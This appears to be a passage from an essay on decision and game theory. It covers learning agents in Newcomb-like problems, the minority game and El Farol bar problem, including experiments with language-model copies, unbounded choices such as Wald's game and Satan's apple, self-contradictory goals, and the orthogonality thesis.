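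In their version of Newcomb's problem, always taking one box earns 10 a round and always taking both earns 5. But whatever policy the predictor expects, taking both earns 5 more than taking one. A learner that keeps trying both actions can therefore settle only on taking both, which earns half as much as always taking one. A learner that stopped exploring could settle on one box, because it would never find out that taking both earns more.

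In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. Some learners take the action with the highest estimated value, except for a small and shrinking chance of trying another at random. They never mix evenly, so they never settle on a policy. Softmax agents instead choose each action with a probability that rises smoothly with its estimated value, and gradually become less random. Bell and colleagues tested softmax agents on a version in which meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of 0 and escaping him is worth 10. The ratifiable policy is then to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time, and the agents reliably found it if they reduced their randomness slowly enough.

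Softmax agents can fail too. Bell and colleagues constructed a problem with three actions in which the only ratifiable policy is to choose each with equal probability, but a softmax agent close to that policy tends to move away from it as it learns. They proved that the agent almost surely never settles on a policy.

They suspect the same of a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10, and the opponent chooses each move with the same probability as the learner. They haven't proved it, but in simulations, learners that mostly took the best-looking action kept switching moves, staying on each one for longer and longer, as in matching pennies. Settling would be worse than switching, because the only ratifiable policy is the even mixture, which earns −3 on average, the lowest score of any policy. Always playing rock would earn 0, because the opponent would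 always play rock too, but the learner would then find that paper would win.

A learner could avoid this trap by estimating the value of whole policies instead of single actions. It would then compare always playing rock with mixing evenly, and prefer rock. Bell and colleagues think this could work in principle but leave open how practical it would be.

### No simple rule works in every game

Other results show that no simple learning rule reaches equilibrium in every game. *Belief Learning* describes a theorem by Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell about rules with limited memory in which a player's behaviour doesn't depend directly on the other player's payoffs. Under every such rule, play fails to converge to equilibrium in some games.

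In 2023, Jason Milionis, Christos Papadimitriou and colleagues studied rules that determine the players' next mixed strategies from their current ones, where small changes in the current strategies cause only small changes in the next. They proved that in some games, no such rule leads to a Nash equilibrium from every starting point, even if it uses everyone's payoffs. The games in that proof are degenerate, meaning that they depend on exact coincidences among the payoffs. A second theorem, about approximate equilibria, doesn't need such coincidences. If the permitted error is small enough, every such rule fails in a set of games that has a positive chance of arising when payoffs are chosen at random.

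The players in Wyeth and colleagues' theorems are not subject to these limits, because their choices can depend on the entire history of play.

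## The minority game and the El Farol bar

In matching pennies, one player wants to match and the other wants to differ. When many people compete for limited space, they all want to differ from the majority. Drivers choosing between two roads each want the one that most others avoid, so an argument for taking a particular road fails if every driver accepts it.

### A bar with too little room

Arthur (1994), in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, imagined 100 people who each decide every Thursday whether to go to El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. The evening is enjoyable if fewer than 60 people come, and otherwise it is better to stay at home. They can't confer, and they know only how many people came in past weeks.

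Any forecast that everyone shares will be wrong, because all 100 people go if they expect a quiet night and nobody goes if they expect a crowd. The election forecast failed because voters reacted to a published number. Nobody publishes a forecast here, but people who reason alike arrive at the same one and make it wrong by acting on it. Arthur concluded that the problem has no "deductively rational solution", because past attendance supports many reasonable forecasts and nobody can work out which one the others will use.

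Arthur therefore simulated customers who learn by trial and error. Each had a small set of forecasting rules, such as "the same as last week" or "the average of the last four weeks", and followed whichever had been most accurate so far. Average attendance always settled at about 60, even though the customers kept switching rules.

Customers could produce that average without adapting. Challet, Marsili and Ottino point out in *Shedding light on El Farol* that customers who drew their forecasts at random from all possible ones would also go about 60 per cent of the time. A harder test is how far attendance strays from 60 in a typical week. A bar that alternates between 20 customers and 100 has the right average but is never well used. By this test, adaptive customers can do worse than customers who decide at random.

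### Six equilibria and no way to choose one

*Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game* (Challet and Zhang, 1997) simplified the problem into what is now known as the minority game. An odd number of players each choose side A or B at the same time, and those on the less crowded side win.

Such games do have equilibria in pure strategies, though people often think they don't. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, for example, describes the bar problem as having none. In a minority game with three players, there are eight outcomes. In two of them, all three players choose the same side and lose, and any one of them could have won by switching. In the other six, one player is alone and wins. If one of the two losers switches, the winner's side becomes the crowded one, so the player who switched still loses. Nobody can gain by switching, so all six outcomes are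 Nash equilibria.

In general, an outcome is an equilibrium if the smaller side has exactly one player fewer than the larger. *The minority game* (Kets 2007) gives a formula for the number of these equilibria, which is 924 for eleven players. The bar problem also has equilibria. If exactly 59 people go, they all enjoy themselves, and a sixtieth person would make the bar too crowded. There are about 2 × 10^28 ways to choose the 59.

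No definite rule does well for the players if they all follow it. They have the same aim and the same information, so the rule sends them all to the same side. Kets notes that the equilibria conflict with a common assumption in game theory, that rational players in identical positions make identical choices. None of the equilibria stands out from the rest either, so players who can't communicate have no way to settle on one.

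The table compares four ways for three players to choose.

| How the players choose | Chance that each player wins | Average number of winners |
|---|---|---|
| All follow the same definite rule | 0 | 0 |
| Each tosses a fair coin | 1/4 | 0.75 |
| They play one pure equilibrium every time | 1 for one player, 0 for the others | 1 |
| They take turns being alone | 1/3 | 1 |

When all three players toss fair coins, each wins only if both other coins land on the opposite side, which happens a quarter of the time. Kets shows that this is the only equilibrium in which everyone behaves the same way. No one wins when all three coins agree, so the average win rate falls short of the best possible. The shortfall shrinks as the number of players grows. With eleven players tossing coins, each wins about 38 per cent of the time, when the best possible average is 45 per cent. With 101 players, the figures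 are 46 and just under 50 per cent.

Taking turns is fair and wastes nothing, but the players need an agreed order, which requires some way to tell them apart. Kets cites some evidence that small groups of people learn to take turns when choosing between roads, but doubts that large groups could.

### Too many players for too little history

In Challet and Zhang's version, the players repeat the game and see which side won each of the last few rounds. A strategy is a table that lists a choice for every possible record of recent winners. If players remember three rounds, there are eight possible records and therefore 2^8, or 256, possible tables. Each player receives a few tables at random and follows whichever would have scored best so far.

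In *Adaptive Competition, Market Efficiency, Phase Transitions and Spin-Glasses*, Savit, Manuca and Riolo measured how much the number of players on each side varied from round to round. Larger swings mean fewer winners. When each player had two tables, the size of the swings relative to the number of players depended almost entirely on the number of possible records divided by the number of players. The players did best when this ratio was about 0.5. Challet and colleagues calculate a critical value of 0.34 for very large populations.

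With 101 players, for example, the swings were smallest when players remembered six rounds, which gives 64 possible records and a ratio of 0.63. The players then did better than if they had all tossed coins. With much longer memories, they did about as well as they would have by tossing coins, and with very short memories they did far worse.

Savit and colleagues explain the bad results as follows. Suppose a record appears for the first time and side A wins the next round. Every table that recommended A after that record gains a point. With few possible records and many players, the record soon appears again, and everyone with a table recommending A now prefers that table. With two random tables each, about three-quarters of the players have at least one such table, so about three-quarters choose A and lose. The tables that recommended B then gain a point, which cancels the advantage, and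 the cycle starts again.

Players do well when their strategy tables differ enough for their moves to cancel out. Kets describes the same pattern in experiments on people choosing between roads. Some drivers switch roads after meeting traffic, while others stay because they expect everyone else to switch. Each habit works only because other drivers have the opposite one. The number of drivers on each road comes close to equilibrium, but individual drivers keep switching.

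The players herd partly because they credit an unused table whenever it recommended the winning side, even if following it would have made that side the crowded one. Kets cites work showing that players who allow for their own effect on the result do converge to a pure equilibrium. Players can therefore be distinguished by differences in their tables and past play, though not by reasoning they all share.

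Copying the most successful player removes those differences. Challet and Zhang repeatedly replaced the worst player with a copy of the best. The whole population improved when each copy had one new table, but the swings became very large when the copies were exact. A later study of the bar problem, *Competition, efficiency and collective behavior in the "El Farol" bar model*, found that when most strategies were in use, agents with the top-scoring ones did worse than the rest, who played more or less at random and benefited from the crowding.

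### Copies that try to differ

Language models make exact copies common, since thousands of people can ask the same model for advice. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested what happens when copies try to differ. They asked 301 people and 16 models open-ended questions, such as naming a city or a colour. Some participants only had to give a valid answer, others earned a reward for matching another participant, and the rest for differing. The table shows how often two people, or two copies of the same model, gave the same answer.

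| Task | People | Copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% |
| Match the other participant | 31% | 72% |
| Differ from the other participant | 4% | 27% |

Copies of the same model were far better than people at matching each other's answers, but much worse at giving different ones. Models varied widely around the average. When copies were supposed to differ, those of DeepSeek-R1 gave the same answer 11 per cent of the time, and those of Gemma 3 27B did so 93 per cent of the time.

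The models' written reasoning often mentioned the need for an obscure answer, but two copies looking for an obscure city can easily pick the same one. Telling a model that it faced an identical copy made little difference. Asking it to list many valid answers and then pick one at random helped, although language models are poor at picking at random. Pairing different models also helped.

Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, told 13 models that each was playing a single round against a copy of itself. Scores ran from −1 for the worst joint outcome to 1 for the best, with 0 for the payoff in a Nash equilibrium. In games that rewarded players for choosing differently, several small models, including Gemma 3 12B, scored below −0.5, but GPT-5.6 Luna, one of two large commercial models in the study, scored at least 0.86.

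Sinishaw and colleagues write that nothing in the game could break the tie between two copies. The high score is hard to reconcile with that claim, because identical copies that choose independently between two actions from identical information can't differ more than half the time. The experiment queried the copies as Player 1 and Player 2, so the stronger models may have used those labels to take different roles. If so, they solved the problem by finding a difference between the players that the minority game doesn't provide.

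Using different models isn't a complete solution, because they can still make similar decisions. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, then compared the rest. More capable pairs were more alike, and whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. The 21 pairs all come from the same seven models, so they provide less evidence than 21 separate observations would. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) also finds agreement among trading models that never communicate, and cites a study of more than 300 models in which the larger, more accurate ones shared the most errors.

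Shared reasoning isn't always harmful in a market. In simulations by Ross and colleagues, each using many copies of one model, prices followed the asset's true value more closely as the copies replaced random traders. But when every copy read the same false commentary that the asset was overvalued, pricing errors rose to between five and seven times the baseline. In the minority game, even accurate shared reasoning fails, because the conclusion stops being true when everyone acts on it.

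### Language models at the bar

Two studies put language models in versions of the El Farol problem. *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (Takata, Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) placed 20 GPT-4o agents on a grid with a bar in the middle. The agents could move and talk to others nearby, and the prompt described the bar without setting a goal. In ten runs, attendance settled slightly above the crowding threshold of 12. The agents often wrote about meeting friends and spreading good cheer, and in one run an agent left to make room for the others. Because the agents could talk and had no stated payoff, the study is better evidence about their social habits than about how well they play Arthur's game.

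In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) removed communication and gave agents points for choosing correctly. In one set of runs, four agents shared a resource that could serve two at a time. Larger models overloaded it in 72.5 per cent of rounds and smaller models in 53.8 per cent, whereas four agents tossing coins would overload it in 31.25 per cent.

Mori and Johnson suggest that more capable models reason alike and so make the same choices. The overload rate doesn't establish this, because four agents who each independently chose to go about three-quarters of the time would cause as many overloads. The models may just have asked for the resource too often. The personalities in their prompts affected how often they asked. With three agents and room for one, agents described as optimists overloaded the resource in 89 per cent of rounds, and agents described as cautious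 in 25 per cent. Mori and Johnson also acknowledge that the runs with large and small models differed in other ways, so model size may not explain the gap.

### When the better model becomes the crowd

*Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026) calculates how many players in the minority game can use a better model than the rest before the advantage disappears.

In their model, the weaker agents lean towards one side after each record of recent winners, choosing it with probability ½ + *e*. The stronger agents notice this and choose the opposite side with probability *q*. On average, each weaker agent adds 2*e* to the lead of the favoured side, and each stronger agent takes away 2*q* − 1. If *f* is the share of stronger agents, the two effects balance when (1 − *f*) × 2*e* = *f* × (2*q* − 1). Solving for the share gives the threshold:

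f* = 2e / (2e + 2q − 1)

If the weaker agents choose their favoured side 60 per cent of the time and the stronger agents oppose it 80 per cent of the time, then *e* is 0.1, *q* is 0.8 and the threshold is 0.2/0.8, or 25 per cent. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and the stronger agents' share of a very large population is below the threshold, they average 0.6 a round and the weaker agents average −0.2, a difference of 0.8.

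Above the threshold, the result depends on whether the stronger agents take one another into account. Chong and colleagues work out two extreme cases:

- **Herding.** The stronger agents keep following the same rule. They are now numerous enough to make their own side the crowded one, so their edge of 0.8 becomes a deficit of 0.8.
- **Sharing.** Only as many stronger agents choose the less crowded side as it has room for. They keep an average edge of 2*e*/*f*, which is 0.4 when they make up half the population.

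In the sharing case, making the model more reliable brings no further gain once the threshold is passed, because the winning side is already full. In every round, some of the stronger agents must also accept a loss, and as in the three-player game, they have no way to know whose turn it is.

Chong and colleagues then ran a pilot with eleven agents, some using Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Each agent saw the last three winning sides and its own recent results, but not which models the others used. The table shows the stronger model's average payoff per round minus the weaker model's, along with the values expected in each of the two cases for a game of this size.

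| Stronger agents | Share | Measured edge | If they herd | If they share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | +0.11 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| 2 | 0.18 | −0.02 | +0.02 | +0.23 |
| 3 | 0.27 | −0.04 | −0.06 | +0.21 |
| 6 | 0.55 | −0.33 | −0.30 | +0.36 |

The results are much closer to herding than to sharing. The stronger model's edge had disappeared by the time two agents used it, and at a share of 0.55 it did clearly worse than the weaker model. When all eleven agents used the stronger model, they lost an average of 0.40 a round, compared with 0.26 when all used the weaker model and about 0.25 expected if all flipped fair coins. Too little history probably wasn't the cause, because eight possible records for eleven players gives a ratio of 0.73, which in the classic game is enough for players with varied tables to coordinate well.

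The reversal could have happened even if the stronger model had never outguessed the weaker one. Six agents out of eleven are a majority whichever side they choose, so any shared rule would hurt them. Chong and colleagues calculate that a rule unrelated to the weaker agents' behaviour would produce a deficit of 0.28 at that share, almost the same as herding. Gemini 3.1 Pro opposed the weaker agents' lean in only 54 per cent of its choices.

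### Why private random numbers didn't help

In principle, the stronger agents could share the winning side by sometimes tossing a coin instead of following their rule. Chong and colleagues gave every agent a private random number each round and told it that it could use or ignore the number. Copies of the stronger model then chose less alike when there were two or six of them, but not when there were three. The stronger model didn't regain its advantage, whatever share of the agents used it, and a lone stronger agent lost the advantage it had without the random numbers.

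Based on the calculations, this is probably because the right amount of randomness depends on how many copies are playing. A lone copy should follow its rule every time, since any coin toss gives up its advantage. In the example with a threshold of 25 per cent, stronger agents who make up half the population need to toss a coin slightly more than two-thirds of the time. Randomizing at a fixed rate raises the threshold and reduces but doesn't eliminate the loss above it.

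Six stronger agents would have needed to toss coins about 86 per cent of the time, according to the same formula and the pilot's own estimates of *e* and *q*. Judging by the logs, they seem to have done so far less often. The stronger agents' choices matched the rule of choosing A whenever their number was below one half 58 per cent of the time. Always following the rule would have given 100 per cent and chance alone would have given 50, so only about a sixth of the choices seem to have followed the number. The agents also had no direct way to know how much randomness they needed, because nobody had told them how many copies were playing.

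These results come from one pair of models, one prompt and very few runs. The reversal at 0.55 is based on two runs without random numbers, and the matching test with random numbers is based on one. The lone agent's advantage of 0.11 is smaller than its standard error of 0.13. The measured threshold of 0.13 is close to the 0.14 that the formula predicts from the estimated *e* and *q*, but with so little data the prediction could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.07 to 0.25. The pilot also can't separate the effect of a model's strength from that of its popularity, because it compared only the stronger model's share with these predictions. Chong and colleagues propose repeating the test with a group of agents that share a mid-range model. If those agents lose as much at the same share, the harm comes from using the same model as everyone else, however good it is.

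## Choices where every option has a better one

In the number-naming game, you name any whole number and receive that much utility. Naming a number takes no time or effort, so whatever you name, a larger number would have been better. The game involves no other players and no predictor, unlike a driver's choice between two roads, where the better road depends on what other drivers do.

Randomizing doesn't help. If a mixture of numbers averages 500, you could name 501 instead. You can improve even on a mixture with an infinite average. Suppose you toss a coin until it lands tails, and name 2 if that takes one toss, 4 if it takes two, 8 if it takes three, and so on. Each possible result adds 1 to the average (½ × 2, ¼ × 4, ⅛ × 8), so the average is infinite. But you would do better by adding 1 to whatever number the tosses gave you. That number is also always finite, so once you knew it, you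 would rather name a larger one.

### When the larger number wins

In 1945, the statistician Abraham Wald described a two-player version in which each player names a whole number at the same time. Whoever names the larger number wins a point from the other, and equal numbers tie. *Existence of equilibria in countable games* (Capraro and Scarsini, 2012) calls it the best-known example of a game with no equilibrium, even in mixed strategies.

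Suppose the game has an equilibrium in which Column uses some mixed strategy. His probabilities add up to 1, so the chance that he names *N* or more shrinks towards zero as *N* grows. Row can therefore get an average payoff as close to 1 as she likes by naming a large enough number. In an equilibrium she couldn't gain by switching, so she must already average 1. By the same argument, Column must average 1 too. But one player's gain is the other's loss, so their averages must add up to 0, which is a contradiction.

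There isn't even an approximate equilibrium, because one of the players always averages 0 or less and could gain almost a whole point by switching strategies.

Wald's game breaks the condition in Nash's theorem that each player has finitely many actions. If neither player could go above 100, both would name 100 and tie. Limiting just one player is also enough to give the game a value. If only Column were limited to 100, Row could name 101 and win every time.

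Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe (2026), in *All Games Have Equilibria*, restore an equilibrium by broadening what counts as a mixed strategy. Ordinarily, the probabilities of infinitely many separate results must add up to the probability that one of them happens. Khan and colleagues require this only for finitely many results. A player can then give every number a probability of zero and still be certain to name some number. Such a player is sure to beat anyone who names a definite number. If both players use such strategies, neither can gain by switching to a definite number, so they are in equilibrium. Khan and colleagues prove that every game with bounded payoffs has an equilibrium if players can use these broader mixed strategies.

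In Wald's game, however, the equilibrium doesn't determine who wins. Whichever player's number we hold fixed, the other's is certain to be larger. Row's average payoff could be anything from −1 to 1. Capraro and Scarsini choose a value by averaging over the two orders of calculation. Khan and colleagues instead look at large finite versions of the game, where the players tie if they are equally good at naming large numbers, and otherwise the better one wins.

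I think this works better as a description of large finite games than as advice. A player can't carry out such a strategy by tossing coins, because any number produced that way has ordinary probabilities.

### Satan's apple

The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinity in ethics* (2019) points out that an infinite series of choices can cause trouble even if each choice has only two options. In an example from Arntzenius and colleagues, Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces. Eve may take as many as she likes, but if she takes infinitely many, she must leave the Garden of Eden. She wants above all to stay, and after that to have as much apple as possible.

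Satan argues that Eve should take piece 1 whatever she does about the others. If she takes finitely many others, one more does no harm. If she takes infinitely many, she has to leave anyway and might as well have more apple. The same argument applies to every other piece, so she takes them all and has to leave.

If Eve chooses all her pieces at once, Satan's argument fails, and she can take a million pieces and stay in the Garden. The argument would work for finitely many choices. Suppose your green trousers go better than your other trousers with everything else you own. One of your possible outfits must be the best, and it must include the green trousers, because otherwise you could improve it by swapping them in. But Eve has no best selection of pieces, so she can't conclude that the best one includes piece 1, piece 2 and so on.

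The puzzle is harder if she decides about one piece at a time, speeding up so that she finishes within an hour. Suppose she can't commit herself in advance and is sure that none of her decisions will influence later ones. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that rationality then requires her to take every piece. A plan to stop after a million doesn't help, because she will have the same reason to take the next piece as she had for the others.

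Arntzenius and colleagues compare her to infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles, each responsible for one piece. Adviser 37 can't affect what the others recommend, so he should recommend taking piece 37. An evidentialist might recommend refusing it, because that would be evidence that similar advisers will do the same. Arntzenius and colleagues reject this reasoning because they are causal decision theorists.

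On their view, Eve is perfectly rational but lacks the ability to bind herself. The binding would have to be extremely reliable. If she had an independent chance of even one in ten million of taking each later piece, she would be certain to take infinitely many.

*Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) argues that if a decision rule leads to disaster only when agents can't bind themselves, that does not excuse the rule. The excuse seems broad, since it would also cover the buyer in the Adversarial Offer, who pays on Monday to cancel a sale because he can't commit to refusing the boxes on Tuesday.

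*Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* calls the pattern a discontinuity at infinity. Each selection of pieces is better than the one before, but the selection they approach, the whole apple, is far worse. This makes Eve exploitable even though her preferences have no obvious defect. After taking every piece, she would pay to return them all, and would then take them all again.

### Is every answer irrational?

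In *How to Think About Satisficing*, Tucker calls problems without a best option "Ever Better Situations" and cites the philosopher Roy Sorensen's view that any choice in them is irrational. Like calling Death in Damascus a rational dilemma, this view doesn't distinguish bad options from much worse ones, so someone who names 2 and someone who names a billion both fail. *The number choosing game* avoids this problem by treating rationality as a matter of degree with no upper limit.

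Its sequel, *Consequences of the Non-Existence of Perfect Theoretical Rationality*, argues against the reply that a perfectly rational agent can pick a number arbitrarily. If you could choose only between 999 and a million, picking 999 would be irrational, and it would be odd if adding larger options made it rational. Requiring a "reasonably large" number doesn't help, because nothing determines how large is reasonable. In the post's example, an agent loses a million utility just before the game. If it then names 999, it is still 999,001 below zero, although it could have named a number large enough to undo the loss.

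A stopping rule can also produce strange trades. An agent that always names a million would refuse to pay two million for the right to play, although it could have named three million and made a profit. An agent that instead names double whatever it paid makes a profit equal to the price, so it should want to pay more.

These examples show that the game gives you no reason to stop at any particular number, but not that stopping is wrong, since any player has to stop somewhere to receive anything.

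### Would a limit on utility help?

Another response is to reject the set-up. Real people have limited time to speak, so there is a largest number they could name, and a finite set of options always has a best member. This explains why the problem rarely comes up in practice, but not what a rational choice would be if the options really were unlimited.

A narrower proposal is that utility must have an upper limit. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* supports this with philosopher Vann McGee's proof that, under reasonable assumptions about their beliefs, agents with unbounded utility can be led to accept bets that together guarantee a loss. In a version by Arntzenius and colleagues, Ivan will toss a coin until it lands tails, and he offers infinitely many bets. The table shows the first four, with empty cells where no money changes hands.

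| First tails | Bet 1 | Bet 2 | Bet 3 | Bet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss 1 | +$3 | −$4 | | |
| Toss 2 | | +$9 | −$10 | |
| Toss 3 | | | +$21 | −$22 |
| Toss 4 | | | | +$45 |

(Bet 1 also loses $1 if the coin never lands tails, which has probability zero.) Each bet is favourable. Bet 2, for example, is worth ¼ × $9 − ½ × $4, or 25 cents on average. But anyone who accepts them all loses exactly $1, because each win is a dollar less than the loss on the next bet.

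The first *n* bets together are worth 2 − 1/2^*n* dollars on average. This total approaches $2 but never reaches it, so there is no best number of bets to accept. Accepting ten brings the average within a tenth of a cent of $2, but you lose $1 about 998 times in 1,000 and have only a 1-in-1,024 chance of winning $3,069. McGee's argument is therefore a problem for an agent that accepts every favourable bet, but an agent that decides about all of them at once doesn't have to accept them all, just as Eve doesn't have to take every piece.

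A limit on utility would block Ivan's bets, because their stakes have to keep growing, but it wouldn't guarantee a best option. Suppose naming *n* is worth 1 − 1/*n*. The value stays below 1, but each number is worth slightly less than the next, so none is the best choice. Eve's apple is finite too, and she still has no best selection. In Wald's game, every payoff lies between −1 and 1, but the game doesn't have even an approximate equilibrium.

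The 1 − 1/*n* game does have a best strategy among the broader mixtures of Khan and colleagues. A mixture that gives each number a probability of zero is worth exactly 1 on average, even though choosing any single number is worth less than 1.

### When a good-enough number is good enough

Many philosophers think you may settle for a good-enough option when there is no best one. In Tucker's example, a genie offers you any level of well-being, and there is no highest level. Tucker cites John Pollock, Michael Slote, David Schmidtz and Bruce Langtry as holding that you can rationally choose some arbitrarily high level. Kraay (2013), in *Can God Satisfice?*, finds a similar idea in replies to several arguments for atheism. These replies hold that God must create a good-enough outcome but cannot, or need not, create the best one.

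Tucker distinguishes this from strict satisficing, which means aiming for a good-enough amount for its own sake and not wanting as much as possible. Someone facing the genie can want as much well-being as possible and stop only because there is no maximum. So even if stopping is permissible here, it doesn't follow that an agent may settle for less when a best option is available.

How much you lose by stopping depends on the payoffs.

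| Number named | Gain from naming ten times as much, if *n* is worth *n* | The same gain, if *n* is worth 1 − 1/*n* | Limit on all further gains, if *n* is worth 1 − 1/*n* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 9,000 | 0.0009 | 0.001 |
| 1,000,000 | 9,000,000 | 0.0000009 | 0.000001 |

With the bounded payoff, you can decide how much you are willing to lose and then find a number that keeps the loss within that limit. For a limit of 0.001, any number from 1,000 upwards will do. The limit is arbitrary, but you can make it small enough that nothing you care about depends on it. With the unbounded payoff, no number keeps the loss within any limit, because the possible further gain is always unlimited. Arntzenius and colleagues therefore think that "pick a very large number" is useful advice only when utility is bounded.

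Both payoffs rank the numbers in the same order, so the ranking alone doesn't determine whether stopping is nearly harmless. But the payoffs can favor different choices when there is risk. Suppose the agent can have 10 for certain, or toss a coin for either 1 or 1,000,000. If *n* is worth *n*, the coin toss is worth about 500,000 and the agent should take it. If *n* is worth 1 − 1/*n*, the coin toss is worth about 0.5 and the agent should take the 10, which is worth 0.9. We need to know how the agent would choose between gambles like these before we can call a number good enough.

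In the two-player game, if Row knows Column's mixed strategy, she can find a number that wins almost every time. Column can do the same to her, so no pair of strategies is nearly optimal for both players.

A series of choices requires a more precise rule. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a choice between taking one unit of value now and waiting, then between two units and waiting, and so on. Someone who always picks the better prospect waits forever and gets nothing. A rule that permits her to stop once the amount is good enough lets her avoid this, but if it also permits her to wait at every stage, she could wait forever without breaking it. The rule therefore has to require her to stop.

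How the rule measures what she gives up also matters. Suppose the amount on offer at stage *n* is 1 − 1/*n*, and she stops as soon as waiting one more stage would add less than 0.001. She stops at stage 32 and gives up as much as 0.03, because the small gains from later stages add up. If she instead stops when all the remaining stages together could add no more than 0.001, she stops at stage 1,000.

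The second rule would also keep Eve in the Garden even if she could not bind herself. If the first piece is half the apple and each later piece is half the size of the one before, the pieces left after the tenth add up to less than a thousandth of the apple. She can stop there, and she will have the same reason to refuse every later piece. But she has to turn down a piece she would slightly prefer to take, so Arntzenius and colleagues would not count the rule as rational. If each piece added as much value as the one before, she would never stop under this rule.

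## What a goal must state before these problems have an answer

The number-naming game has an answer only if someone adds a rule for stopping. The other problems also need an added assumption, and each assumption has a drawback.

| Case | What is missing | What would supply an answer | What that costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | A pair of definite moves that neither player would change | Free randomizing that the opponent can't foresee | The theory no longer recommends a definite move |
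| Death in Damascus | A city that still looks better once the man has chosen it | A coin that Death can't foresee, or a theory such as FDT in which the prediction changes with the choice | The coin limits Death's powers, and FDT lacks a full definition |
| Programs that do the opposite of a prediction | A predictor that always answers and is right about every program able to consult it | A predictor that may stay silent, or programs that can't consult it | The predictor no longer covers every program |
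| Agents that predict equally powerful agents | A predictor that can belong to the world it predicts | A reflective oracle, which may answer borderline questions at random | No program can compute the oracle, and all the agents must share it |
| Learning against a learner | Beliefs that cover a wide range of opponents and still allow a best response | A set of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that set | The known large set relies on a shared oracle |
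| The minority game | A way for identical players to choose differently | Labels, a rota or a mediator | Somebody has to tell the players apart |
| Naming the largest number | A largest number | A finite list of options, or a good-enough threshold | The limit is arbitrary |

In all seven cases the goal is clear. Anyone can check whether the coins matched, whether the man survived or which number the player named. The difficulty comes from the situation, because someone responds to the choice or the options never run out. The goal of predicting every program correctly is also clear, since each forecast is either right or wrong, but no program can achieve it. A few other goals have a deeper problem, because no outcome consistently counts as achieving them or as failing to.

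### Goals that contradict themselves

*Paradoxical Desires* (Jerzak, 2018) describes two acquaintances, Mal and Ben. Mal most wants Ben not to get what he most wants, and Ben most wants Mal to get what she most wants. If Mal gets her wish, Ben doesn't get his. But his wish was for her to get hers, so she doesn't get it. If Mal doesn't get her wish, then Ben gets his, which means that she gets hers after all.

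Matching pennies has a similar structure, since one player wants to agree and the other wants to differ. But in that game, the faces of the pennies determine who wins. Mal's and Ben's wishes are each only about whether the other comes true, so nothing like the pennies determines the outcome, and randomizing can't help them.

Jerzak contrasts Mal and Ben with friends who each want to eat wherever the others most want to eat. The friends may never settle on a restaurant, but any restaurant would be consistent with their wishes. They have too many fixed points, whereas Mal and Ben have none.

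Jerzak argues that two people can have Mal's and Ben's desires at the same time. Otherwise, Ben would change what Mal wants just by thinking kindly of her. Also, if Mal destroys Ben's job applications and knocks away whatever he reaches for, the best explanation is that she wants to thwart him, whatever he wants. Jerzak concludes that such desires are neither determinately satisfied nor determinately unsatisfied.

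It is even harder to deny that software could have such goals, because a programmer could write the scoring rules in two lines. System A scores 1 minus B's score, and B scores the same as A. If every score must be 0 or 1, no pair of scores satisfies both rules. If fractions are allowed, both systems score ½. If each score depends on the other system's score from the day before, and both start at 1, the scores repeat every four days. Fractions or delays make the rules consistent, but the systems still have nothing to do, because no action by either one affects any score.

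### Which goals can an intelligent agent have?

Self-referential goals also matter for the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012) proposed in *The Superintelligent Will*. This is the claim that an agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake. Bostrom allowed some exceptions. For example, a mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

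Armstrong writes in *General Purpose Intelligence* that the orthogonality thesis, "taken literally, is false". He defends a narrower thesis that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal isn't too complex to use and doesn't refer intrinsically to the agent's own intelligence. A goal is too complex if, for example, the agent needs twenty years each time it checks what the goal is.

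One of Armstrong's examples is an agent that wants to prove the Gödel statement for the being it would be if it were more intelligent. A reasoner's Gödel statement is one it can't prove if it is consistent. Suppose an agent at any level of intelligence can prove the Gödel statements of lower levels but not its own. At level 1, the agent wants to prove the statement for level 2. It can do so by upgrading itself to level 3, but its goal is then to prove the statement for level 4. The goal is unreachable because "the being I would be" refers to a different being after each upgrade. A designer could fix this by naming level 2 in the goal, which the agent could then achieve by upgrading to level 3.

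An agent can have a goal that it can't achieve. Armstrong gives the example of disproving *modus ponens* within classical logic. *Modus ponens* is the rule that lets you infer B from A and "if A, then B". An intelligent agent would soon realize that disproving it means proving classical logic inconsistent, which mathematicians have occasionally tried to do. So a goal isn't an exception to the orthogonality thesis just because it's impossible. The exceptions are goals that an agent can't combine with high intelligence, or can't do so for long.

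The goal "be less intelligent than you are" is impossible if read literally, because nothing can be below its own current level. By Armstrong's reasoning about *modus ponens*, an agent might still have this goal, though his narrower thesis does not cover it. If the goal means "be less intelligent than you are today", the agent can achieve it with one small reduction and keep nearly all its intelligence. If it means "be less intelligent than you were a moment ago", the agent has to keep becoming less intelligent, and Bostrom's exception applies.

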